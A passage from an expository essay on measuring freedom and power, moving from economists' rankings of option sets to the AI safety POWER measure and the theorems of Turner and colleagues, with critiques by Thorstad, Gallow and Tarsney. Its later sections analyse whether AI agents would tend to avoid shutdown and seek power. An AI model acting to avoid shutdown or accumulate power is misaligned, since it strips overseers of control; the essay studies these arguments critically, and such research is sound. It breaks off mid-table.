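Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rules that avoid this. One ranks sets by their best option and uses the number of options only to break ties. Another ranks them by the number of options and uses the best option to break ties. A more cautious rule ranks one set at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options. If neither set meets this condition, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

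Under these rules, the quality of options below the best still doesn't matter. The three economists also examined a fourth rule, which compares the best options, then the second best, and so on until two differ in quality. Amartya Sen objected that counting treats dreadful and excellent options alike, and proposed a pairing rule instead. One set ranks at least as high as another if each option in the second can have its own partner in the first that is at least as good. The set {E, T} ranks above {T, O} because engineering can be paired with teaching, and teaching with office work.

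The table applies the rules to Jill's jobs and shows which set each one ranks higher.

| Rule | {E} or {T, O} | {E} or {E, O} | {E, T} or {E, O} | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | {T, O} | {E, O} | tie | How good the options are |
| Weighted sum | {T, O} | {E, O} | {E, T} | That Jill can take only one job |
| Best option | {E} | tie | tie | Every option except the best |
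| Best option, then number | {E} | {E, O} | tie | How good the other options are |
| Number, then best option | {T, O} | {E, O} | tie | Quality, unless the numbers are equal |
| Best option and number together | unranked | {E, O} | tie | How good the other options are |
| Best, then second best, and so on | {E} | {E, O} | {E, T} | Everything after the first difference |
| Sen's pairing | unranked | {E, O} | {E, T} | How large the differences in quality are |

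The two cautious rules still settle most comparisons. Foster reports that with five options, none of them tied, the rule that requires the rankings by best option and by number of options to agree leaves about 10% of comparisons undecided, and Sen's pairing rule leaves about 15%.

None of these rules explains why Jill should care about jobs she won't take. Foster thinks departures from the best-option rule look ad hoc without such an explanation. His explanation is that people are often unsure what they will want when the time comes to choose.

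### People who learn to want little

The weights so far have come from Jill's own preferences. This respects her judgement, but it also means that anyone who can change her preferences can change her score.

Foster mentions that Jill might come from a small village where people press her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. Suppose the village allows women to do only office work. With Jill's original weights, this cuts her weighted sum from 13 to 3. If the pressure then works, and she comes to give engineering and teaching no weight and office work a weight of 6, her score rises from 3 to 6 although she has gained no option. Opening the other two occupations to her would then add nothing to her score. The best-option rule gives the same misleading result. Despite its faults, a plain count stays at one option out of three.

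*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino, 2014) describes two contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow and has no alternative to being a communist. Rose lives in New York and spends her free time on party propaganda, though she could have chosen many other ways of life. Both have the option they like best, so the best-option rule ranks them equally. Yet many people would say that Rose is freer and that her life is better for it.

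Contentment alone doesn't prove that someone has adapted. Vasilij might have become a communist anywhere. The measurer can't tell from his current preferences, and needs to know how he formed them. If someone's preferences changed after options closed, the measurer can keep the earlier weights, or calculate the score with both sets of weights and report the difference. This would show what happened to Jill, but it wouldn't help a woman who had absorbed the village's view in childhood, because she had no earlier preferences.

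### What a reasonable person might choose

The measurer could instead ask what a reasonable person might want. Jones and Sugden took this approach in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu developed it in 1998, using a set of preference rankings that a reasonable person could hold. For example, reasonable people might disagree about whether engineering or teaching is better, but all put office work last.

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu explain one of the rules from the 1998 paper. The rule scores set A against set B by counting the options that some reasonable person would choose from A and would still choose from B if they were added to it. It then scores B against A in the same way. {E} and {T, O} tie at one each because office work doesn't count when teaching is available. {E, T} beats {E, O} by two to one, and adding office work to {E} makes no difference.

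This protects Jill from the chieftain only if the list of reasonable preferences comes from outside the village. Nobody in the village thinks it reasonable for a woman to want to build bridges, so if the list came from there, her loss of engineering would again not count. Berlin's list has the same weakness where it refers to the values of the person's society.

Puppe and Xu take a more general approach, calling an option essential to a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. This definition allows several answers to which options are essential. An option might be essential because some reasonable person would pick it. Or Jill could treat a job as essential if it is at least as good as the one she has now, and treat every job on offer as essential if none is that good.

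Puppe and Xu compare two sets by combining them, finding the options that are essential to the combined set, and counting how many of those each original set contains. This is the plain counting rule if every option is always essential, and the best-option rule if every set has exactly one essential option. In effect, each option has a weight of one or zero, depending on which other options are in the comparison.

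That dependence can make the ranking circular. Suppose a commuter could travel by car, on foot, by bicycle, or on any of three buses. A reasonable person might choose any of the buses if they had no car. Nobody who had a car would take a bus, though some would still walk or cycle for exercise.

- The three buses beat walking and cycling by three to two.
- Walking and cycling beat the car by two to one.
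- The car beats the three buses by one to zero, because the buses are no longer essential.

No assignment of numbers to the three sets can reproduce this ranking. Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such circles only if a single ranking of the options, possibly with ties, picks out the essential options in every set. Reasonable people can still disagree, but together their views must pick out the same essential options as one person's preferences could. This severely restricts an approach designed to allow for many points of view.

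### The value of having freedom as such

Ian Carter objects to all such weights in a measure of freedom, whoever sets them. In his interview with Costella, he argues that people debate how much freedom citizens have because they think freedom is valuable as such, apart from the value of the particular things it lets anyone do. If they are right, the value of a set of options depends partly on how much freedom it contains. If that amount were defined by what the options are worth, the measure would only restate the value of worship, voting and so on.

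In the table of two societies, the weighted sum of 520 comes almost entirely from worship. Someone who already knows that worship is important and that one society bans it learns nothing more from the total. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka concluded from this sort of redundancy that political philosophers can drop the idea of overall freedom and discuss particular freedoms instead. Carter agrees that weighted measures make the idea redundant, but he thinks Dworkin and Kymlicka were wrong to consider only weighted measures.

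*Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett, 2015) explains why freedom might be valued as such, drawing on Carter and others for reasons why a state should hold back from judging what its citizens' options are worth. The state may be mistaken, and even its correct judgements don't amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them in practice. Experiments in living lead to discoveries that benefit everyone. Acting on one's own values is part of a good life. It is also wrong to coerce people for reasons they can reasonably reject.

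The possibility of mistakes is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose officials give 20 options a weight of zero, and have a 5% chance of being wrong about each, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 20 is valuable is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Banning all of them would probably remove a valuable option, even though the officials have no good reason to defend any particular one.

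This is a reason to give the 20 options some weight, but not to give them as much as options that nearly everyone values, because being fallible is different from knowing nothing. Garnett therefore thinks a measure for liberal states should have two parts, one for the value of particular liberties and one for the value of liberty as such. Carter has called the weighting in such measures arbitrary. Garnett replies that the weighting depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which people can debate like any other question.

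These reasons can seem to favour variety over number. If a state recognizes only marriages between a man and a woman but issues the licence in many fonts and layouts, its citizens have many options but very little protection if the state is wrong about marriage. Garnett raises this example as an objection to counting options, but he still defends a plain count as one component of a neutral measure.

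Pellegrino denies that freedom has any value of its own. One of his arguments compares three men. Ludwig, a gifted pianist, never chose music, because somebody put him in front of a piano when he was five. Franz chose the violin late and became an acclaimed performer. Wolfgang chose freely throughout his life and failed at one venture after another. Pellegrino ranks Franz's life above Ludwig's and Ludwig's above Wolfgang's, and argues that anyone who values freedom as such must rank Wolfgang equal to Franz and above Ludwig. That follows only if nothing besides freedom has value. Carter doesn't hold that view, so he can say that Ludwig's music outweighs Wolfgang's freedom.

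Pellegrino's more serious objection is that if every option adds some fixed value simply by being an option, enough otherwise worthless options will outweigh any valuable one. Suppose each option adds 1 and a valuable option adds a further 1,000. A set containing only the valuable option then scores 1,001, while a set of 1,002 worthless options scores 1,002. Pellegrino calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion. Capping the value that the number of options can add would block it, as would making each extra option add less as the set grows. Either change gives up the idea that value rises in proportion to the amount of freedom.

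Pellegrino himself thinks that freedom lets other things have their value. Franz's career is better than Ludwig's because Franz chose it, but his choice would have had no value without the music.

### Kramer's multipliers and Carter's reply

Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), tries to combine the amount of freedom and the importance of particular freedoms in a single measure. Like Carter, he starts with the physical extent of the actions open to a person. He then applies what he calls evaluative multipliers, which make important freedoms count for more. If all the acts in the table of two societies had the same physical extent, and worship had a multiplier of 3, the society with traffic lights would score 20 + (3 × 5) = 35 and the other would score 60. Only a multiplier above 8 would produce Taylor's verdict, so how far the measure departs from a plain count depends on how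 large Kramer lets the multipliers be.

Kramer recognizes that a weighted measure may seem to confuse the value of freedom as such with the value of particular freedoms, so he restricts the multipliers to values that freedom in general promotes or partly constitutes. If freedom in general contributes to autonomy, for example, then a particular freedom can count for more because it matters for autonomy. In a passage that Garnett quotes, Kramer says that people sometimes misjudge which freedoms are significant, "but very often their judgements prove to be correct".

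Carter tells Costella that he has never understood why the restriction should resolve the objection. A multiplier for worship still depends on the value of being free to worship in particular, even if fewer values can justify the multiplier. Carter accepts that weighted measures are useful and that the value of particular freedoms matters, but he objects to calling such a measure "freedom" because the name hides how much freedom a person has.

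Carter is right that information is lost. A hundred options with a multiplier of 1 and ten options with a multiplier of 10 both score 100, if the options are equal in extent, and nobody could tell from the score which person has the wider choice, though two separate figures would show it. Kramer's view fits ordinary speech, because most people would say that a country without religious liberty is less free, without adding that they mean the value of its freedom and not the extent. People who report both figures can still disagree about which one should be called freedom.

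Cote agrees with Carter that the quality of a person's options doesn't affect how much freedom those options offer, but he thinks it does affect how valuable that freedom is in itself. If so, Carter may be right to leave weights out when measuring the amount of freedom, but wrong to suppose that freedom's value in itself depends only on that amount.

### From freedom to power

Much of Carter's case concerns how a state should treat people, and that part doesn't apply to power. Respect for a citizen's autonomy may be a reason not to grade her options, but it gives an investor no reason to avoid grading a company's options, or a general an enemy's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, some philosophers also value freedom because, even when a person is unable to do something, it can matter morally that nobody else is the cause. Power has no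 counterpart to this, since it consists in what the agent is able to do.

The distinction between an amount and its value applies to options. If each product and each valve counts as one option, a stationery firm with 10,000 products has more options than a water company with six valves. Weighting the options by the firms' own aims measures how well each firm can do for itself, and the stationer may score higher. Weighting them by what matters to the town measures how much each firm can help or harm the residents, and the water company scores far higher. Both are reasonable measures of power, and a report that gives only one should say whose weights it uses.

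Using the agent's own weights is particularly risky when the aim is to find out what it could do to others. A retired locksmith who cares only about his garden gives no weight to his ability to open every front door in the street. By his own weights, he would lose no power if somebody stole his tools, but while he has them he can still get into his neighbours' houses.

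## Measuring power when the agent's goals are unknown

Importance weights depend on somebody's aims, and an observer may not know the agent's. The observer can still estimate how well a set of options would serve each goal the agent might have, then average over those goals. Economists developed this idea for people who don't yet know what they will want. AI safety researchers later reached nearly the same formula for machines whose goals nobody knows.

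### Preference for flexibility

Jill likes engineering best, so under the best-option rule the chance of a teaching job adds nothing unless she might change her mind before she has to choose. In 1979 the economist David Kreps analysed this reason for keeping options open, which economists call a preference for flexibility.

Foster turns this into a ranking that he calls effective freedom. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good whichever of her possible preferences the person turns out to have. His example is Kamala, who on some evenings wants a film full of dancing and on others a film full of fights. Three of the films she might see have these values for her:

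| Film | Wants dancing | Wants fights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixed film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action film | −3 | 3 | 0 |

With the musical and the action film, she gets 5 on a dancing evening and 3 on a fighting evening. With the musical and the mixed film, she gets 5 and 0, so the first pair offers more effective freedom. Adding the mixed film to the first pair makes no difference, because she would never pick it. With the mixed film and the action film, she gets 0 and 3. Effective freedom doesn't rank this pair against the musical and the mixed film, because it is worse on a dancing evening and better on a fighting evening.

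How many pairs of option sets the ranking can compare depends on how many preferences Kamala might have. If she could have only one, effective freedom ranks sets the same way as the best-option rule. If she could have any preference, one set ranks at least as high as another only when it contains every option in the other.

Kenneth Arrow wanted a measure that ranks every pair. In 1995 he proposed giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option:

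U(A) = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> max<sub>a in A</sub> u<sub>j</sub>(a),

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability of preference j and u<sub>j</sub>(a) is the value of option a under it. If Kamala's two moods are equally likely, every film on its own is worth 0. The musical and the mixed film together are worth 2.5, the mixed film and the action film 1.5, and the musical and the action film 4.

Arrow's measure gives a complete ranking, but that ranking depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If we double all the numbers for fighting evenings, Kamala's order of preference in each mood stays the same, but the pair of the mixed film and the action film is now worth 3 and overtakes the pair of the musical and the mixed film, which is worth 2.5. As Foster notes, people who use Arrow's measure have to agree on the utilities and the probabilities first.

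Kamala benefits from the longer list only because she learns her mood before choosing. If she had to buy the ticket a week ahead, the musical and the action film together would be worth no more than either alone. The mixed film, which is useless when she knows her mood, would then suit a cautious buyer because its value can't fall below 0.

The same formula works when an agent's goals are unknown, but the uncertainty is now the observers' rather than the agent's. Kamala doesn't know what she will want, so she has a reason to want a longer list of options. An AI system may have definite goals that the people watching it don't know. Their uncertainty gives them a reason to average over its possible goals, but it doesn't give the system a reason to want flexibility.

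### The definition of POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to agents that act step by step. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training systems by reward). The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The agent receives that number as its reward each time it visits the state, and a reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

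The POWER of a state s is

POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>R∼D</sub>[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)].

- D is the goal distribution, which gives probabilities to the reward functions the agent might have.
- V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if R is its goal.
- R(s) is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change that.
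- E<sub>R∼D</sub> is the average over reward functions, using the probabilities in D.
- (1 − γ)/γ changes a total into an average per step, because the weights on all future steps, γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ).

POWER is the reward per future step that an agent in a given state could achieve, averaged over the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues describe it as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

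### The count returns

Suppose the agent can move from s to any of *n* states, and then stays there for good. It will go to the state with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average value of the best of *n* rewards. Let each reward be an independent random draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best is below some number x only if all *n* are, which has probability x<sup>n</sup>. The average of the best is then

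∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − x<sup>n</sup>) dx = n/(n + 1).

| Options | POWER | Gain from one more option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

An agent with more options always has more POWER here, so the ranking is the same as under the counting rule. The sizes of the differences change, however, because going from one option to two adds more POWER than going from ten to a hundred.

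Arrow's measure gives the same fractions in a case Foster describes, where every possible preference order is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With nine options in all, a set of one is worth 5 on average, a set of two 6.67 and a set of three 7.5, ten times the figures in the table. Foster thinks this shows how unrealistic the assumptions behind simply counting options are. It would be very odd for a person to be equally likely to have any of the 362,880 possible orderings of nine careers. The assumption is less strange for an observer who knows nothing about the agent, but most observers know something.

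How quickly the gains from extra options shrink depends on the agent's goals. In the table they shrink fast because one random option is already fairly good on average. They shrink more slowly when few outcomes are valuable to the agent. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being worth 1 to the agent and is otherwise worth nothing. POWER is then 0.01 with one option, 0.096 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred, so the first tenfold increase in options raises POWER nearly tenfold and the second raises it more than sixfold.

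POWER also depends on how the agent can use its options over time. An example from Turner and colleagues has two rooms with two states each. In the first room, the agent can stay in either state forever. In the second, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one after a single step, so it can be in the upper state at most every other step. The agent can reach two states in either room, but with γ = 0.9 its POWER is 0.67 in the first room and 0.59 in the lower state of the second. A shut-down agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 0.50.

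They use similar cases to argue that POWER is a better measure than empowerment. Suppose an agent visits one of two states today and one of two others tomorrow. The agent can reach either of tomorrow's states whether or not today's choice determines tomorrow's, so its empowerment over that final state is 1 bit in both cases. But if today's choice determines tomorrow's, the agent can't always have the better state on both days. With independent rewards and equal weight on the two days, its average reward is 0.62 per day when the first choice determines the second and 0.67 when it doesn't.

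### Importance weights come back

Simply counting options measures power only if the goal distribution treats all outcomes alike and makes their values independent. Both assumptions matter. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the distribution, and that if the agent is certain to want only to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

Suppose an intruder in a computer network wants exactly one thing, which is worth 1 to it, and nothing else has any value to it. An observer thinks there is a 70% chance that it wants the payroll records and a 10% chance that it wants each of three printers. Access to the payroll records alone then has an expected value of 0.7, and access to all three printers has an expected value of 0.3. The expected value of a set of options is the sum of their importance weights, where each option's weight is the probability that the agent wants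 it.

Adding weights gave a poor result for Jill because she could take only one of the jobs counted in the sum. The intruder will also use only one of its options, but the objection doesn't apply because the observer doesn't know which one, and each weight is the chance that the intruder will use that option.

Values that move together bring back judgements of similarity. Take the red bus and the blue bus, with each bus's value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

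- If the agent always values the two equally, having both is worth 0.50, the same as having one.
- If their values are independent, having both is worth 0.67.
- If the agent likes one exactly as much as it dislikes the other, so that the values add up to 1, having both is worth 0.75, as much as three independent options.

Foster suspects that opposed preferences of this last kind explain much of the example of Kamala's films. The goal distribution therefore replaces two sets of judgements, about importance and similarity, with one. An observer has to make that judgement somehow, and giving every state on a list equal probability just leaves it to whoever wrote the list.

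### Most relabellings of a goal

Turner and colleagues try to avoid choosing a distribution over goals by comparing each goal with every version of it that rearranges the same rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the method with a simplified game of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

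| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. Any three different numbers would give the same count, so the values don't have to be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The general theorem applies when state A contains a copy of state B, meaning that after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, the agent can do everything from A that is worth doing from B. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any goal distribution, at least as many of its relabellings give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A. If A also offers something useful beyond the copy, then for at least one goal distribution, more relabellings favour A than favour B.

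A second result compares two actions. If one opens up a copy of everything the other opens up, and the agent can't reach either region any other way, then for most relabellings, in the same sense, the first action leads to more POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal. This holds at every discount rate. A third result is that very patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward, tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more places to settle. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could settle in at least two others, most relabellings favour avoiding shutdown. In the full game of Pac-Man, the player can settle in thousands of final states by staying alive, but only one by going left.

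These results assume a good deal:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally for its reward function.
- One part of the environment contains an exact copy of another. Irregular randomness can spoil the match.
- Every relabelling counts once, however likely or unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the last of these. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Tarsney adds that the theorems cover only goals that are sums of discounted rewards, so they are much narrower than Bostrom's thesis.

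POWER is an average of how well optimal agents can do, but an example in the same paper shows that they don't always tend to seek it. Going north leads to a state with POWER of 0.75, from which the agent can settle in any of three places. Going north-east leads to a state with POWER of 0.67, from which it can settle in only two of them. But if rewards are independent and evenly spread, north-east is the better move with probability two thirds, because going north is a detour for most goals. An observer who expected the agent to take the step with more POWER would therefore usually be wrong. POWER is still higher to the north because the agent can also reach a third place, which is sometimes much better than the other two.

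POWER also counts anything the best possible plan could achieve, even if the agent has no way to find that plan. For example, a reader could follow a plan that includes buying the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best plan the agent knows. In their illustration, an agent that acts at random scores 0.50. In the same environment, it scores 0.75 once it can find three of the five final states, and 0.83 once it can find all five.

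### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that decisions be optimal. They consider any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function or a training signal. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever its setting makes it choose A, rearranging the setting makes it choose B. If each setting that leads to A has *n* such rearrangements, and no two rearrangements give the same result, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A, because each setting that leads to A can be paired with its own *n* settings that lead to B. In the Pac-Man table, each of the two cases in which death is best has two partners in which survival is best, so the ratio is two to one in favor of survival.

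This result is broader and stronger than the earlier theorem, which showed only that the larger set of outcomes is favored at least as often as the smaller one. When decisions depend on the value of outcomes, the larger set's advantage grows roughly with the ratio of the two sets' sizes.

The theorem covers different kinds of retargetable agents. A procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's endings at random counts, since Pac-Man survives two times in three whatever the procedure's setting. This happens because he survives in most of the endings, not because the procedure has a motive to keep him alive. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always goes left, which isn't retargetable.

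Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. A learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its rewards cannot send it elsewhere. Another algorithm, Go-Explore, searches the game much more thoroughly and can reach far more of it, so changing the items' values can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power for most reward settings. The inference is hard to dispute, because people want training methods that can produce many different behaviours. The speculation requires dangerous outcomes to outnumber safe ones, which no experiment on an Atari game can establish.

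The paper lists cases where the result should not worry anyone. The system may share human interests, or its decisions may not be retargetable. Or retargeting may change only its immediate actions, not where it ends up.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. He argues that the theorems would support fears of catastrophe only if they showed that many agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. A tendency to keep options open is much weaker than that. An agent that thinks shutdown is the best outcome would even be seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, by shutting itself down, because doing so achieves its goal.

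Thorstad's best argument is about how many states count as shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, the theorem implies that most relabellings favour entering it.

The same thing happens in a simpler case, where an agent can settle in one shutdown state or in any of nine others. Shutdown is best in 10% of relabellings. If we describe shutdown as 91 different dreams, one of those dreams is best in 91% of relabellings.

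Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have only two replies. They can say a sophisticated agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, but then they have given up counting states and must say what agents care about. Or they can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make agents harmless.

The first answer is better, though it makes the argument less simple. A system whose goal is to make steel gets no steel in any of the 91 dreams, so the dreams' values move together and the network is worth little more than a single state. Most goals that people give to AI systems concern things outside the system, so it is plausible that they distinguish many more outcomes among the things a running system can do than among the ways it can be off. That would still favour avoiding shutdown, but the support comes from a claim about the goals that the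 theorem doesn't establish. Dreamland is a problem about the level of description, like the one that made Ana and Ben change places when the count moved from cities to routes.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore designers and morality. A passer-by could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these four acts would favour one of the last three, but nobody concludes that a fairly decent person is likely to harm her. The objection is right about any agent whose goals we have some evidence about. It doesn't help much with an agent whose goals came from a training process that its developers don't fully understand, because we don't know whether that agent is decent.

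He also objects that Turner and colleagues treat machines as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider an inadequate model of human thought. The extension to other decision procedures partly answers this objection, because it doesn't depend on how an agent reasons. But it still assumes that rearranging the settings rearranges the choices, which might not be true of an agent that weighs reasons for and against being shut down.

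### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last bias supports the idea that agents keep their options open, but he finds no such support for the rest of Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. Bias here means only that the agent makes a particular choice, out of N, with a probability above 1/N, so the effect could be very small.

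The first and third biases can work against each other. An action that allows more choices later is part of more plans, so it is more likely to be part of the agent's favourite. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be the favourite. Suppose an agent can have outcome x, outcome y, or a coin toss between z and w, and that the four values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The coin toss beats x half the time and y half the time, but it beats both only 29% of the time. A third certain outcome would beat both one third of the time. The coin toss does so less often because averaging two values makes a very high result rarer. Which bias is stronger depends on the decision, and Gallow doesn't think there is a general answer.

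Even a strong bias towards keeping options open might not threaten people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards preserving options from a bias towards maximizing the chance that they remain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that the strength of the desire for power matters, since a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors if it cares a little about the people who live in them.

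Gallow's results and the POWER theorems both show that random goals favour having more choices later. They differ mainly on what follows from this. Resources nearly always give an agent more that it can do, so a bias towards later choices implies a bias towards resources when the resources are free and nothing else changes. The inference is much less secure when getting the resources means a fight with an uncertain outcome.

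### From random goals to trained systems

Turner's statements about the theorems have varied in confidence. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli is more guarded. It explains that the paper uses "reward function" loosely to mean a trained agent's goals, and it cites another 2022 piece by Turner, which argues that capable systems don't necessarily come to aim at reward. Reward changes the network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something else.

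This reservation does not affect POWER as a measure, because POWER describes what an agent could achieve for various goals, wherever they came from. It does weaken the prediction, because relabelling the rewards in training is different from relabelling the goals of the finished system. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

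Tarsney concedes to both critics that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He sets out to prove a version for any goals over final outcomes, starting from an observer who has no reason to favour one outcome over another. He thinks that if random goals tend to favour power, it is hard to be very confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed this tendency. But he finds it unclear whether removing it will be difficult.

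Suppose a system can settle in one shutdown state or any of nine other states. If its goal is a random relabelling of these outcomes, it has a 90% chance of preferring to avoid shutdown. Now suppose its developers are 95% sure that they have trained it to accept being switched off, and treat its goal as random otherwise. The chance that it prefers to avoid shutdown is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. If they are only 50% sure, the chance is 45%. Counting outcomes gives the 90% figure, but the developers have to study the system to find out how likely it is that their training worked.

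## Positions that cannot be ranked by power

POWER gives every position a number, but the number depends on which goals the observer thinks the agent might have. Tarsney examines how far positions can be compared without that judgement. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. Some pairs of positions have a clear order under this definition, but for others he proves that no ranking can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

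Suppose a town council will pay for a bridge, a library or a pool, and picks the project by a weighted draw. A councillor's seat determines which weightings she can choose. If she can choose either of two weightings, she can also pick between them at random, with whatever odds she likes, and so get any weighting in between. The possible weightings form a triangle, with one project certain to be picked at each corner, and each seat lets her choose from some part of the triangle.

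Tarsney then considers which seat a "random agent" would take. The agent gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and takes the seat whose best lottery has the highest expected value, choosing at random if two seats are equally good. The observer doesn't know the values and assumes only three things about them:

- Any rearrangement of the same values among the outcomes is equally likely.
- No range of goals has a probability of zero.
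- The agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes.

The values don't have to be independent or evenly spread, although they were in most of the POWER calculations. A ranking of positions counts as predictive only if it correctly predicts the agent's tendency for every goal distribution that meets these conditions.

### When one set contains another

Under Tarsney's simplest relation, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. A seat that lets the councillor choose between the bridge and the library therefore gives more power than a seat that makes the bridge certain. If she prefers the library, she takes the seat with the choice. If she prefers the bridge, both seats are equally good, so she picks at random. Leaving aside exact ties between projects, she takes the seat with the choice 75% of the time.

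The tendency can be much weaker. If one seat offers ten projects and another offers the same ten plus one more, the extra project is her favourite with probability 1/11. She therefore takes the seat with eleven projects with probability 1/11 + ½ × 10/11, or about 55%.

Most of that 55% comes from random choices between equally good seats. Gallow points out that a longer menu can have drawbacks, such as the time spent deliberating or the resentment of people with shorter menus. If the eleventh project brought even a tiny drawback, about ten in eleven random agents would take the seat with only ten projects. The fact that one menu includes another is therefore weak grounds for predicting an agent's choice, unless the extra options have no drawbacks.

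Interiority is more demanding because the larger set must surround the smaller one. From any lottery in the smaller set, the agent must be able to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose one seat gives each of the three projects a fixed chance of 1/3, while another lets the councillor raise any project to 1/2 and leaves the other two at 1/4. She does better in the second seat by raising her favourite, unless she values all three equally. A random agent therefore takes the second, more powerful seat with probability 1.

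She would also accept some risk to get the more powerful seat. If she values the projects at 1, 0.5 and 0, the fixed draw is worth 0.5 to her and the more powerful seat is worth 0.625. She would try for that seat even if the attempt had a nearly 20% chance of leaving her with her least favourite project.

This bears on Gallow's complaint that power can be useful merely by definition, in the same sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they also show when an agent may be willing to give something up or take risks to get power. How much it would give up still depends on its goals.

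Inclusion and interiority apply to several of the usual convergent instrumental goals. An agent that survives can usually choose not to act, which leads to roughly what would have happened if it had been destroyed. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Resources such as money, energy and computing power may widen the set in every direction, though Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous. He also admits that real choices rarely fit either relation exactly, because most open some possibilities and close others.

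### When the outcomes have different names

Neither relation can compare a seat that guarantees the pool with one that offers a choice between the bridge and the library, because the two seats have no outcome in common. But an observer who knows nothing about the councillor's goals has no reason to treat the pool differently from the bridge. Tarsney therefore lets the observer relabel the outcomes before checking whether one set contains the other, much as Turner and colleagues do for parts of an environment. If the pool and the bridge swap names in the first seat's set, the second seat's set contains it. A random agent takes the second seat two thirds of the time, because that is the chance that her favourite project is the bridge or the library.

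When every option leads to one certain outcome, relabelled inclusion is the same as the counting rule. A set of five outcomes always contains a relabelled copy of any set of two. If the two sets don't overlap and exact ties are ignored, a random agent chooses the larger one with probability 5/7, or about 71%. In these cases, the counting rule ranks every pair of sets and correctly predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

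The prediction can fail once options only change the odds. In an example from Tarsney, applied here to the council, one seat comes with a fixed draw and the other with a choice of two:

| | Bridge | Library | Pool |
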